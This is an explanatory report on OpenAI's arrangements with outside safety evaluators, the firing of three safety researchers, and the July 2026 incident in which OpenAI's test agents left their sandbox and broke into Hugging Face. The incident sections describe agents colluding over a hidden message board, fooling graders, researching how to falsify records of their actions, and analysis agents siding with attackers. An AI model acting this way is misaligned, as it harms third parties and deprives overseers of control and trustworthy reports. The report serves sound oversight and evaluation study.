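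Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information, which the protocol calls attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. Besides protecting secrets, attestation helps prevent errors, since employees can be wrong and offhand remarks are poor evidence. But if an engineer says a monitor was switched off for a week and OpenAI won't attest to this, Apollo needs the monitor's records. If those are outside its scope, it can't publish the fact. It can still say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

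Rules on conflicts of interest mostly serve both security and safety. The protocol provides for disclosure of conflicts and for cooling-off periods, which in other industries make people wait before they move between an auditor and the company it audits. Someone who went straight from an evaluator to a rival developer would take knowledge of OpenAI's methods with them, and an evaluator who hoped for a job at OpenAI might write a gentler report. But such rules also shrink the pool of people who can do the work, because few experts understand frontier training and they move between organizations. Mikita Balesni, for example, was a founding member of Apollo before he worked at OpenAI.

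Financial conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market fee, refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, and keeps people with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. Goodfire's case is the most awkward. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a possible buyer is still an unusual client for an independent evaluator.

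The last part of the protocol, on publication, lets OpenAI redact confidential information and request a delay. As with coordinated disclosure, a delay makes sense for a flaw that OpenAI can fix, such as a way to get past a monitor, but much less sense for a finding about the company's own conduct. Delay is also a bigger problem here than with ordinary software. Even if Apollo's four months had begun on the day of the announcement, they would run until mid-March 2027, and by then OpenAI may be using a newer model internally.

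Apollo's redaction terms are fairly good as written. OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". OpenAI can still cite security or competition, and a company can usually find something confidential in an embarrassing passage. How well the terms work therefore depends a lot on whether Apollo can dispute OpenAI's claim that something is confidential.

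Transluce accepted a stricter term, which bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI has a security reason for this, since attackers are less likely to target a model they have never heard of. But METR and Apollo both argue that some of the worst dangers arise before release, and this term keeps findings about those models from the public. If Transluce caught an internal model deceiving its developers in a way that OpenAI's tests missed, the full report to the Safety and Security Committee would include the finding, but the public version would omit it. A narrower rule could have let Transluce publish the finding without naming the model or describing its abilities.

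### The right to describe limits

Both evaluators kept the right to tell readers about these restrictions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, and it will list in each report the questions it couldn't assess. Transluce will describe its working conditions in AEF-1, a standard format from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators use the same format, readers can compare the terms different companies offer.

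Evaluators' right to disclose what they were not shown poses very little security risk to OpenAI. A sentence such as "we did not see the records of internal use" gives nothing useful to a thief or a rival, but from it readers know not to take the report as evidence about internal use. The right is less useful when evaluators don't know what they are missing, since they can't disclose that they weren't shown a system they have never heard of.

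### One part of one model's training

In early December, less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly about what Apollo would see. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained in a post that OpenAI was treating the full scope of Apollo's work as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision while talks continued.

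OpenAI's November announcement supports Apollo on one point. For the first stage alone, it promised access to selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems had flagged. That access covers more than one model and more than one part of training. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, concluded in a memo that OpenAI offered less access than it had announced, and that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

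Chen's word "initial" suggests a different reading, that OpenAI may have meant to start with one part of one model's training and add the rest later. OpenAI had divided the assessment into two stages, and Apollo's first report deals only with training. But Meinke wrote about the *full* scope, and if he is right, the assessment largely leaves out three of Apollo's four claims. The two statements don't settle which account is correct, and neither company has published the text of the agreement, which would settle it.

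According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had earlier said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Asked about Meinke's comments, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "leaned into safety and walked the walk on it". Her answer did not address how much Apollo can see. As of 5 December the two sides were still talking.

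Whichever side is correct, the right to describe limits seems to have been useful already. Outsiders learned about the restriction from Meinke's post months before any report was due, when OpenAI could still change it.

### Why scope can restrict an audit as much as redaction

An evaluator can still let a redacted finding shape its overall verdict, but if the company narrows the scope of the evaluation, people outside the company may never learn what the evaluator would have found. A narrow scope also looks better to readers, because the report has no blacked-out lines and every sentence in it may be true.

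The problem is worse for claims that something never happened, such as Apollo's claim that no model attempted subversion during internal use. One attempt would disprove that claim, but to support it, an evaluator needs to look through most of the places where an attempt could have happened. Records from one part of one model's training cover almost none of those places.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose a model's training has ten stages and there is a 10% chance that one of them, equally likely to be any of the ten, taught the model to subvert its controls. An evaluator examines one stage perfectly, finds nothing, and publishes all its evidence. The chance of a problem falls only to 9.1%:

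0.10 × 0.9 ÷ (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90) = 0.091

Now suppose an evaluator examines all ten stages and reports that it found nothing, but the company redacts every piece of evidence. A reader who can't check the work might allow a 20% chance that the evaluator would miss a real problem. The chance of a problem then falls to 2.2%:

0.10 × 0.2 ÷ (0.10 × 0.2 + 0.90) = 0.022

The redacted report would be as weak as the narrow one only if the reader thought the evaluator missed nine problems in ten. This assumes that the company can't redact an unfavourable verdict and that the evaluator is honest.

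It also assumes the stages are equally risky, which they probably aren't. If half the danger lay in the one stage the evaluator examined, the chance would fall to about 5%. So a narrow scope is much less harmful if it covers the most dangerous part, and it matters who chooses the scope. METR's first assessment also covers a single run, but that run is OpenAI's largest, and METR decides what to look for within it.

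Evaluators who look at only one part of training can also miss problems that develop gradually. Apollo Research cites its earlier work with OpenAI, which found that as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over what the user had asked for. An evaluator with checkpoints from only one stage might see a mild version of this and not notice that it was growing. The same work found that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated, so tests are a poor substitute for records of how a model acts in ordinary internal use.

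### OpenAI's terms and Anthropic's

The table compares OpenAI's terms with the ones METR has at Anthropic.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo | OpenAI with Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Nearly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records; approved employees | A handful of models with raw chains of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
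| Scope | Broad, though Anthropic could decline individual requests | Four claims about subversion; the two sides dispute how much this covers | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Redaction | Narrow under the October terms; any non-public information in the November report | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
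| Delay | METR published a week after its November project ended | OpenAI can request one | OpenAI gets the report before release and can request a delay |
| Right to describe limits | Yes, including whether findings depended on redacted material | Yes, including declined attestations | Yes, including declined requests for access |

The companies differ more on access and scope than on redaction. Anthropic mainly restricts what METR can publish, whereas OpenAI puts more limits at the start on what assessors can see and examine. Anthropic's approach makes its security team's job harder, because more people see more secrets, but it lets at least one outside group judge nearly everything. Anthropic's approach is better by the calculation above, provided readers trust the evaluator.

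OpenAI's terms barred Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. Under the same rule, METR's November report would have had to leave out the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models and the analysis METR based on them.

### The critics, and the case for starting small

Many safety researchers think that OpenAI has retreated from Altman's promise, and some expected it to. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter of 8 October by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, warned that the company might give auditors "much more limited access and scope". OpenAI had just dismissed the three safety researchers, so they had a grievance, but the November terms confirmed much of their warning. After the announcement, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

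Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Reading staff conversations would help evaluators find problems they had not thought to ask about, which a list of agreed documents cannot do. But Slack access is also the hardest of the critics' requests for a security team to grant. Messages mix safety discussions with training methods, customers' business and personal matters. Cathedral's agents reportedly found discussions of advanced models in Anthropic's Slack. OpenAI could instead let evaluators search selected channels on its own machines and log every query.

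Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators are good choices with valuable projects, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. He also thinks the program clearly falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the program as meeting the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in late September. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge. Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access".

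A company still has good reasons to start with a small program. OpenAI says that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A small pilot limits the loss if an evaluator's account or a badly designed rule causes a leak. It also lets the company learn which controls hinder evaluators before admitting more people. An evaluator who examines one claim thoroughly may produce more useful work than one who looks quickly at everything.

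Outside researchers had also recommended starting now. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, argues that embedding evaluators allows deeper access under stronger security controls than earlier arrangements did. Charnock, Casper and others who wrote it also wrote the earlier papers on access levels. But the paper recommends continuous assessment, which goes well beyond six weeks or four months, and detailed public reports at least every quarter. It also recommends that evaluators cover at least three areas: how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's pilots concentrate on alignment and monitoring, and none focuses mainly on agents' permissions.

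The case for a narrow pilot depends on what OpenAI does next. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* warned in September 2026 that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on companies' decisions.

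According to Faisal, OpenAI also uses the program to argue against government-led oversight, saying that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting groups such as Apollo. A pilot that teaches OpenAI how to admit outsiders safely is worth having even if it examines very little. But to replace government oversight, it would have to examine enough to find the problems a government would look for, and Apollo says it can't yet do that.

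## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff about six weeks before it announced its terms for outside assessors. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked closely with outside safety organisations, and both say OpenAI gave this as the reason. The third, Jasmine Wang, says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information and that it did not punish anyone for speaking out.

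### From the first report to OpenAI's reply

The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October 2026. Its sources alleged that the three researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the same day that it had parted ways with three people, whom it did not name, and said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the alleged violations included work involving an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026).

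The three researchers kept quiet for a week. On 8 October they published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety and Security Committee, and each posted a short account on X.

OpenAI said in a statement the next morning that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In the same statement, OpenAI cited a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

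In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI says that the three broke its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also told Fortune about a pattern of violations but did not connect the dismissals with METR, as Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. These statements are consistent if contact with an evaluator was one of several alleged violations. OpenAI has not published a list of them, so outsiders can't tell how much that contact mattered.

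### What each of the three says

The letter and the posts give a separate story for each person.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Studied whether people can monitor models' reasoning; technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they stood |
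| Mikita Balesni | Tested models for misalignment; worked with other companies on keeping models open to monitoring | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any, he removed sensitive details first, and he kept his managers informed |
| Jasmine Wang | Program manager who co-led the work on safety cases | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |

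Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says nobody told him what he had said to METR that was wrong or when he had said it, and nobody put anything in writing.

Balesni's outside contacts extended beyond one evaluator. Korbak and colleagues write that he was seeking commitments across the industry, which required talking to outsiders at length. They say he discussed this work with board members and top executives, and understood that it had senior support. In his post, Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three researchers with any specific concerns. He predicted that it would not, because he considers the stated reasons for the dismissals a pretext.

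Wang mostly describes a fault in the email system. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own without showing whose they were, and she could not remove the access herself. She clicked on a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked the IT department again to remove the access. The letter also mentions a rumour about a board-level memo that somebody had shared. The three say OpenAI never raised this with them.

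### Facts, disputes and motives

No one disputes that OpenAI investigated the three researchers and then dismissed them, or that Korbak was METR's technical contact for an investigation OpenAI had invited METR to carry out. Wang agrees that she opened an email she shouldn't have seen. METR could say what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR.

OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues say the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was writing its internal policies as it went along. Both could be right, because a company can have a clear rule against giving confidential information to outsiders and still leave staff unsure how it applies to an outsider the company has asked to examine confidential records.

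They also disagree about motive. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. All three had been outspoken. In September Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Wang called it dangerous to speed towards AI that improves itself. But many of their colleagues had said similar things, which counts against the idea that OpenAI was punishing criticism. According to the letter itself, 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July petition on slowing automated AI development. And three weeks before his dismissal, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he could say so.

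That makes retaliation for their posts alone rather unlikely, but it doesn't clear the company. Balesni was working towards limits on the kinds of models OpenAI and its rivals could build, and Korbak was helping outsiders investigate an embarrassing incident. Such work could harm a company far more than a gloomy post, so a version of Balesni's charge could be true even at a company that tolerates criticism. Nobody has produced direct evidence for it. The three were in quite different situations, but OpenAI discusses them as a group in its statements, so a reader can't tell whether all three did something serious or whether a strong case against one has made the other two look worse.

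OpenAI has ordinary reasons not to publish its findings. The findings may contain the secrets at issue, and former staff may sue an employer that publicly accuses them. But withholding the details from the accused doesn't seem to protect any secret, since they already know whatever they allegedly shared. The details might reveal how the company monitors its staff, which would justify hiding how it found a message, but not which message it found. OpenAI could also show the whole file to its Safety and Security Committee, but it hasn't said whether it did.

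### When informing outsiders is part of the job

Security teams treat anyone who uses legitimate access to share information externally without approval as an insider risk. Because they can't observe intent, they watch for behaviour such as opening files outside one's usual work, writing often to people elsewhere, and editing internal documents before sending them out. An employee assigned to help an outside evaluator does all of these things. METR was slow to notice a stolen key because its normal testing looked so much like abuse, and a company monitoring its own safety staff has similar difficulty telling normal work from misuse.

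An outside evaluator might ask an employee why a monitor missed a model's misbehaviour. The reason might be that the monitor was built for an older model and does badly on a new one, which the company hasn't announced. The evaluator needs to know this to understand the failure, but a security team would see an employee telling an outsider about an unreleased product. If the employee asks for permission each time, the investigation may take months, but answering without permission means depending on someone later agreeing with that decision.

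Unclear rules push staff towards silence, because telling an evaluator too much can cost them their jobs, while telling it too little carries almost no risk, since the evaluator probably won't find out. Even if OpenAI was right about all three people, their former colleagues would have good reason to become more cautious, because they don't know what the three did. In her post, Wang warned those still at OpenAI that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

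Vague rules are also bad for security. A real leaker can claim they were only helping an evaluator, and the company has no document to show otherwise. So the security team should want written rules as much as the safety team does.

### Rules a company could write in advance

A company could settle most of this before an evaluation starts by sorting information into classes and deciding who may share each one. The following is one possible version:

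| What an evaluator might ask for | Default rule | Who decides doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Records within the agreed scope, such as monitoring logs from a named training run | Named staff may share them without asking | The manager of the evaluation |
| An explanation of those records | Named staff may give it and keep a short note of the subject | The manager of the evaluation |
| Training methods, designs of unreleased models, product plans | Staff need written approval | One safety manager and one security manager, within two working days |
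| Model weights, passwords, network layouts, customers' data | Staff never share them in conversation or by message | Nobody; any access goes through a separate controlled system |
| Signs that the company is misleading the evaluator | Staff may use a protected channel without telling their managers | A board committee, or a regulator where the law provides for it |

The deadline in the third row stops a security manager from blocking a request by not answering it. If the two managers disagree, the request should go to somebody above both. The last row is necessary because a company that controls every conversation can hide its own misconduct. This row is also the most likely to worry a security team, because a dishonest employee could abuse the channel. Limiting who receives these reports would contain most of that risk.

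The rules should also say what happens after a mistake. An employee who accidentally names an unreleased model and reports it the same day is much less dangerous than one who hides it, but if both expect dismissal, neither has a reason to report it. A company could promise a warning for a first honest error and keep dismissal for deliberate or repeated violations. It could also promise written reasons for its decision and a review by someone who didn't take part in it.

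Such rules would have helped Korbak and OpenAI most, because an investigator could have checked his messages against the agreed list and identified which ones broke the rules. They would have helped Balesni less, because much of his work was with competing companies, which may not have signed a confidentiality agreement. He would have needed written terms for that project. The rules would not have helped Wang. If her account is correct, ending her access automatically after the recruiting work would have prevented the episode. RUSI's researchers recommend the same control for evaluators' accounts.

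### What OpenAI has said about its own rules

Little about OpenAI's rules is public. Its statements refer to "established company procedures" and "clear policies" without quoting either. In 2024 it published a policy on raising concerns, which covers complaints inside the company and reports to government agencies. That policy is for people who think something has gone wrong, but Korbak was answering an evaluator's questions as part of his normal work.

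The letter asks OpenAI to "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". OpenAI told NPR that it agreed with the letter's recommendations, and an unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo, which OpenAI shared with NPR, that the company "strongly" agreed. This seems to conflict with the claim that the three broke clear policies, because a company whose rules were already clear would have had little to set out. Perhaps OpenAI meant that it agreed with the letter's general aims, or that its rules on confidentiality were clear but its rules on evaluators were not.

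The November terms for Apollo Research are a partial answer because they settle which employees its team can talk to freely. An approved employee would also want to know which subjects the approval covers and what happens if they say too much.

The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI continued that work, and METR was among the evaluators with which it signed agreements in November.

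### Monitoring models' reasoning

The second of the letter's three recommendations concerns what OpenAI builds. Developers use other software to check a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and a model is "monitorable" to the extent that this works. Before joining OpenAI, the three researchers had started a position paper on such monitoring with others from across the industry. The paper called it a new and fragile opportunity for safety.

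Korbak had worked on finding the main cause of a drop in the monitorability of OpenAI's Astra-class models. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues write that the most capable models are becoming less monitorable, and they ask OpenAI and other frontier developers not to go ahead with developments that reduce monitorability further while safety depends on it. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describing monitorability as "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", so the two sides seem to agree about the problem. According to BNN Bloomberg, OpenAI replied that keeping advanced models monitorable would take a commitment from the whole industry, itself included. That is weaker than what Korbak and colleagues request, because a company that waits for everyone else can carry on in the meantime, although one that stops alone may only lose ground to less careful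 rivals.

This subject also became connected to the dismissals. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published an article, evidently based on a leak, about a secret technique behind the Astra model and the security concerns around it. The three researchers say they were not the source, do not know who was, and had no reason to leak it, because the article damaged their attempt to negotiate limits between companies. Their explanation is plausible, since rivals negotiate less openly when they expect the press to report on the talks. But a leaker would also deny it, and outsiders cannot check.

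Industry-wide limits also conflict with secrecy, because companies need to know roughly what kind of model design they are agreeing to avoid, and that design may be one company's most valuable secret. This conflict exists even without leaks, since the main danger is that a competitor would copy the design. Companies could avoid part of the problem by agreeing on a result instead of a method, such as how often a monitor must catch planted misbehaviour, and letting an outside evaluator test each company's models. The evaluator would then need access to unreleased models, and staff like Korbak to explain them.

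### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over confidentiality before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner worked on the "Superalignment" team, which was looking for ways to control AI much more capable than people, and Izmailov had worked on safety for a time. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI accused both of leaking confidential information. OpenAI did not say at the time what they had allegedly leaked. The Decoder guessed that it might concern Q*, a secret research project that the press had reported on some months earlier.

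Aschenbrenner gave a different account two months later, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Mowshowitz summarises it in *OpenAI #8* (2024) and warns that it is only one side. Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or important research secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board, and OpenAI's human resources department gave him a warning for it. Later, a lawyer questioned him about his views on AI and security and about his loyalty to the company. OpenAI then dismissed him and, he says, told him the memo was why he was fired rather than warned again.

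He said the alleged leak was a document about future safety and security measures that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive, and that colleagues often shared such documents this way.

In July 2024, OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with how he described its security. His account and OpenAI's conflict on whether the memo led to his firing, and no public document settles it. Even if the memo did lead to his firing, he may have broken a rule by sending the other document outside the company. If it didn't, and his account of the warning is true, OpenAI still warned an employee for telling its board about a security weakness.

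Aschenbrenner's case reverses the usual sides, because he wanted *more* security and says the company used confidentiality against him. A memo that lists a company's weak points would help an attacker, so OpenAI had a good reason to keep it from the public and most of its staff. That reason did not apply to the board, which is part of the company and accountable for its security. A confidentiality rule that stops staff from telling the board about a security hole leaves the hole open longer.

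His account of the document resembles Balesni's account of his own work. Both men say they removed the sensitive details before sharing anything and followed the normal practice of the time, and that the company later treated this as a breach. OpenAI may enforce its rules selectively. Researchers may also be poor judges of what is sensitive, which would be a good reason to have a second person check a document before it leaves the company.

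### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, the same month as Aschenbrenner's interview, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports, and about half of them did not give their names. AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

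The immediate background was a dispute about OpenAI's exit agreements. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a collection of press reports on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers departing employees' fear that they would lose their shares if they refused to sign. OpenAI promised not to take the shares away.

VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints the letter, which asked companies for four things:

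- no agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risks;
- an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
- a culture of open criticism that still protects trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request asked companies to accept leaks in some circumstances. Few safety requests could conflict more directly with a security rule. Platformer complained that the signatories gave few details of the recklessness they alleged. The complaint is fair, but one would expect few details from people who say that confidentiality agreements prevent them from voicing their concerns.

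The conditions for raising safety concerns have changed since then. In 2026, OpenAI staff publicly criticised the company under their own names. OpenAI now has a Safety and Security Committee, created about a week before the 2024 letter appeared, and the three researchers addressed their own letter to it. California has given some AI workers legal protection when they report serious dangers. Independent organisations of the kind the 2024 letter wanted to receive complaints now work inside the companies, so talking to them is a routine part of some people's jobs.

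The 2024 signatories wanted protection for employees who go outside the company because its own procedures have failed. Korbak and Balesni say they stayed within their jobs and kept the company's secrets, and they do not claim to have gone outside the company for that reason. A company that had granted all four of the letter's requests could still have dismissed them in the same way. None of the requests covers what staff may tell an evaluator the company has invited in, a question few employees had needed to ask by June 2024.

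## Disclosure after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Tomek Korbak helped METR investigate an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack when AI agents running on those models left the isolated test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, the AI model host. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and they were mostly trying to cheat on the test. Over the next two months, OpenAI had to decide what to tell Hugging Face, its software suppliers, governments, rival developers and the public, and when.

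### Who knew what, and when

The dates up to 20 July come from OpenAI's technical report, except the date of Hugging Face's announcement, which comes from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents get around limits on reaching the internet and one another | One team at OpenAI |
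| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents using a hidden message board; on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal system, shuts it down and reports a software flaw to its maker, JFrog | More of OpenAI's security staff; JFrog, about the flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's servers | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
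| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI agent and says it has told law enforcement | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI doesn't yet suspect its own models |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the connection, and it tells Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
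| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| Early August | OpenAI executives describe the earlier events of May and June | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | The public |
| 4–5 September | Reuters reports that agents also took over a German website, and OpenAI confirms it | The public |

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the break-in the same day it connected its agents to it, and told the public the next day. Nearly all the earlier delay happened inside the company. One team noticed the agents' behaviour in late May, about 46 days before the first entry into Hugging Face. The staff who responded on 27 June also knew about the message board, but the leaders handling the next incident, on 5 July, did not know it existed or understand why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and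 the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

Hugging Face spent several days defending itself without knowing whose agents had attacked it. According to a Reuters report summarised by Pierluigi Paganini (2026) on Security Affairs, someone had alerted the FBI long before OpenAI realised what had happened. Investigators were presumably looking for a criminal or a foreign state. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer.

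OpenAI treated the software flaw and the agents' behaviour very differently. It reported the flaw to JFrog within a day of finding the damage. It has a written policy for such reports, including who reviews them and how to contact the supplier, but by its own later account it had no clear standard for telling outsiders that its agents had been secretly working together. The flaw affected one supplier's product, whereas the behaviour might have appeared at any company training similar models.

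The agents also exploited an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing platform. The public learned this in late July, when Modal's chief technology officer spoke to Reuters, according to Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm*. OpenAI's August report names Modal and quotes its confirmation that its platform was not compromised. The report calls another affected company only "Organization 1". The agents had used the account of one of that company's customers to store files. Leaving out the name protects a company that did nothing wrong, and readers lose very little.

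The first public accounts were thin, and some were wrong. On 24 July Fortune (2026) quoted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that the company was still investigating. Forlini (2026) points out in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that by 29 July Hugging Face had published far more than OpenAI. But according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face had to correct its account of how long the attack lasted, and on 30 July it corrected what it had published about other organisations' part in it. Publishing quickly can therefore hurt bystanders, though Hugging Face was able to correct its mistakes within days.

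Government officials mostly had to ask for information. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI to preserve its records because the company might have broken state and federal laws. On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, led dozens of members of Congress in demanding details from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which had reported security lapses of its own. Casar's office described both replies as insufficient in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

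Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released its logs. It also hadn't revealed how often its models had reached the internet without permission, or whether it had informed any government agency. OpenAI had a good security reason to keep the raw logs from the public, since they contain working attacks and other people's passwords. But the number of earlier incidents would give an attacker nothing to use, and it would have helped Congress judge whether the July incident was an isolated failure.

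### What METR could see and publish

OpenAI invited METR to investigate and agreed terms with it on 29 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

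The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test's design had contributed. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That left out the events of May, the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems, the company's response, and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern.

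The investigators began with about 80 transcripts of agents' work that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more, and had about 285 by the end of the first visit. On 3 August they proposed a much broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it. METR then estimated in its draft that its transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' relevant activity. OpenAI checked the estimate, put the share at roughly 30%, and invited METR back to examine a fuller set.

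The final set of about 1,300 transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the main message board. METR writes that OpenAI provided them to address the gaps METR had noted in its draft. A company has a reason to supply missing data if it expects a public report to say that investigators saw less than a third of the activity. At the first stage, the investigators had too little information to know how much was missing.

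The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not use the internal model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had restricted access to it, and they had to request data rather than search OpenAI's systems directly. There was far too much text for three people to read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. METR caught the analysis agents making errors and siding too readily with the attackers, and could not rule out that the analysis included lies.

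METR found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to fool the software that graded the test. Some researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR could always give a general description of the scope and terms of its work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased others and labeled the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of a method, citing intellectual property, which is a concern about competitors more than attackers. METR wrote that, apart from what the report noted,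 OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers therefore got most of the evidence on the agreed questions, much more than they would get from METR's November report on Anthropic.

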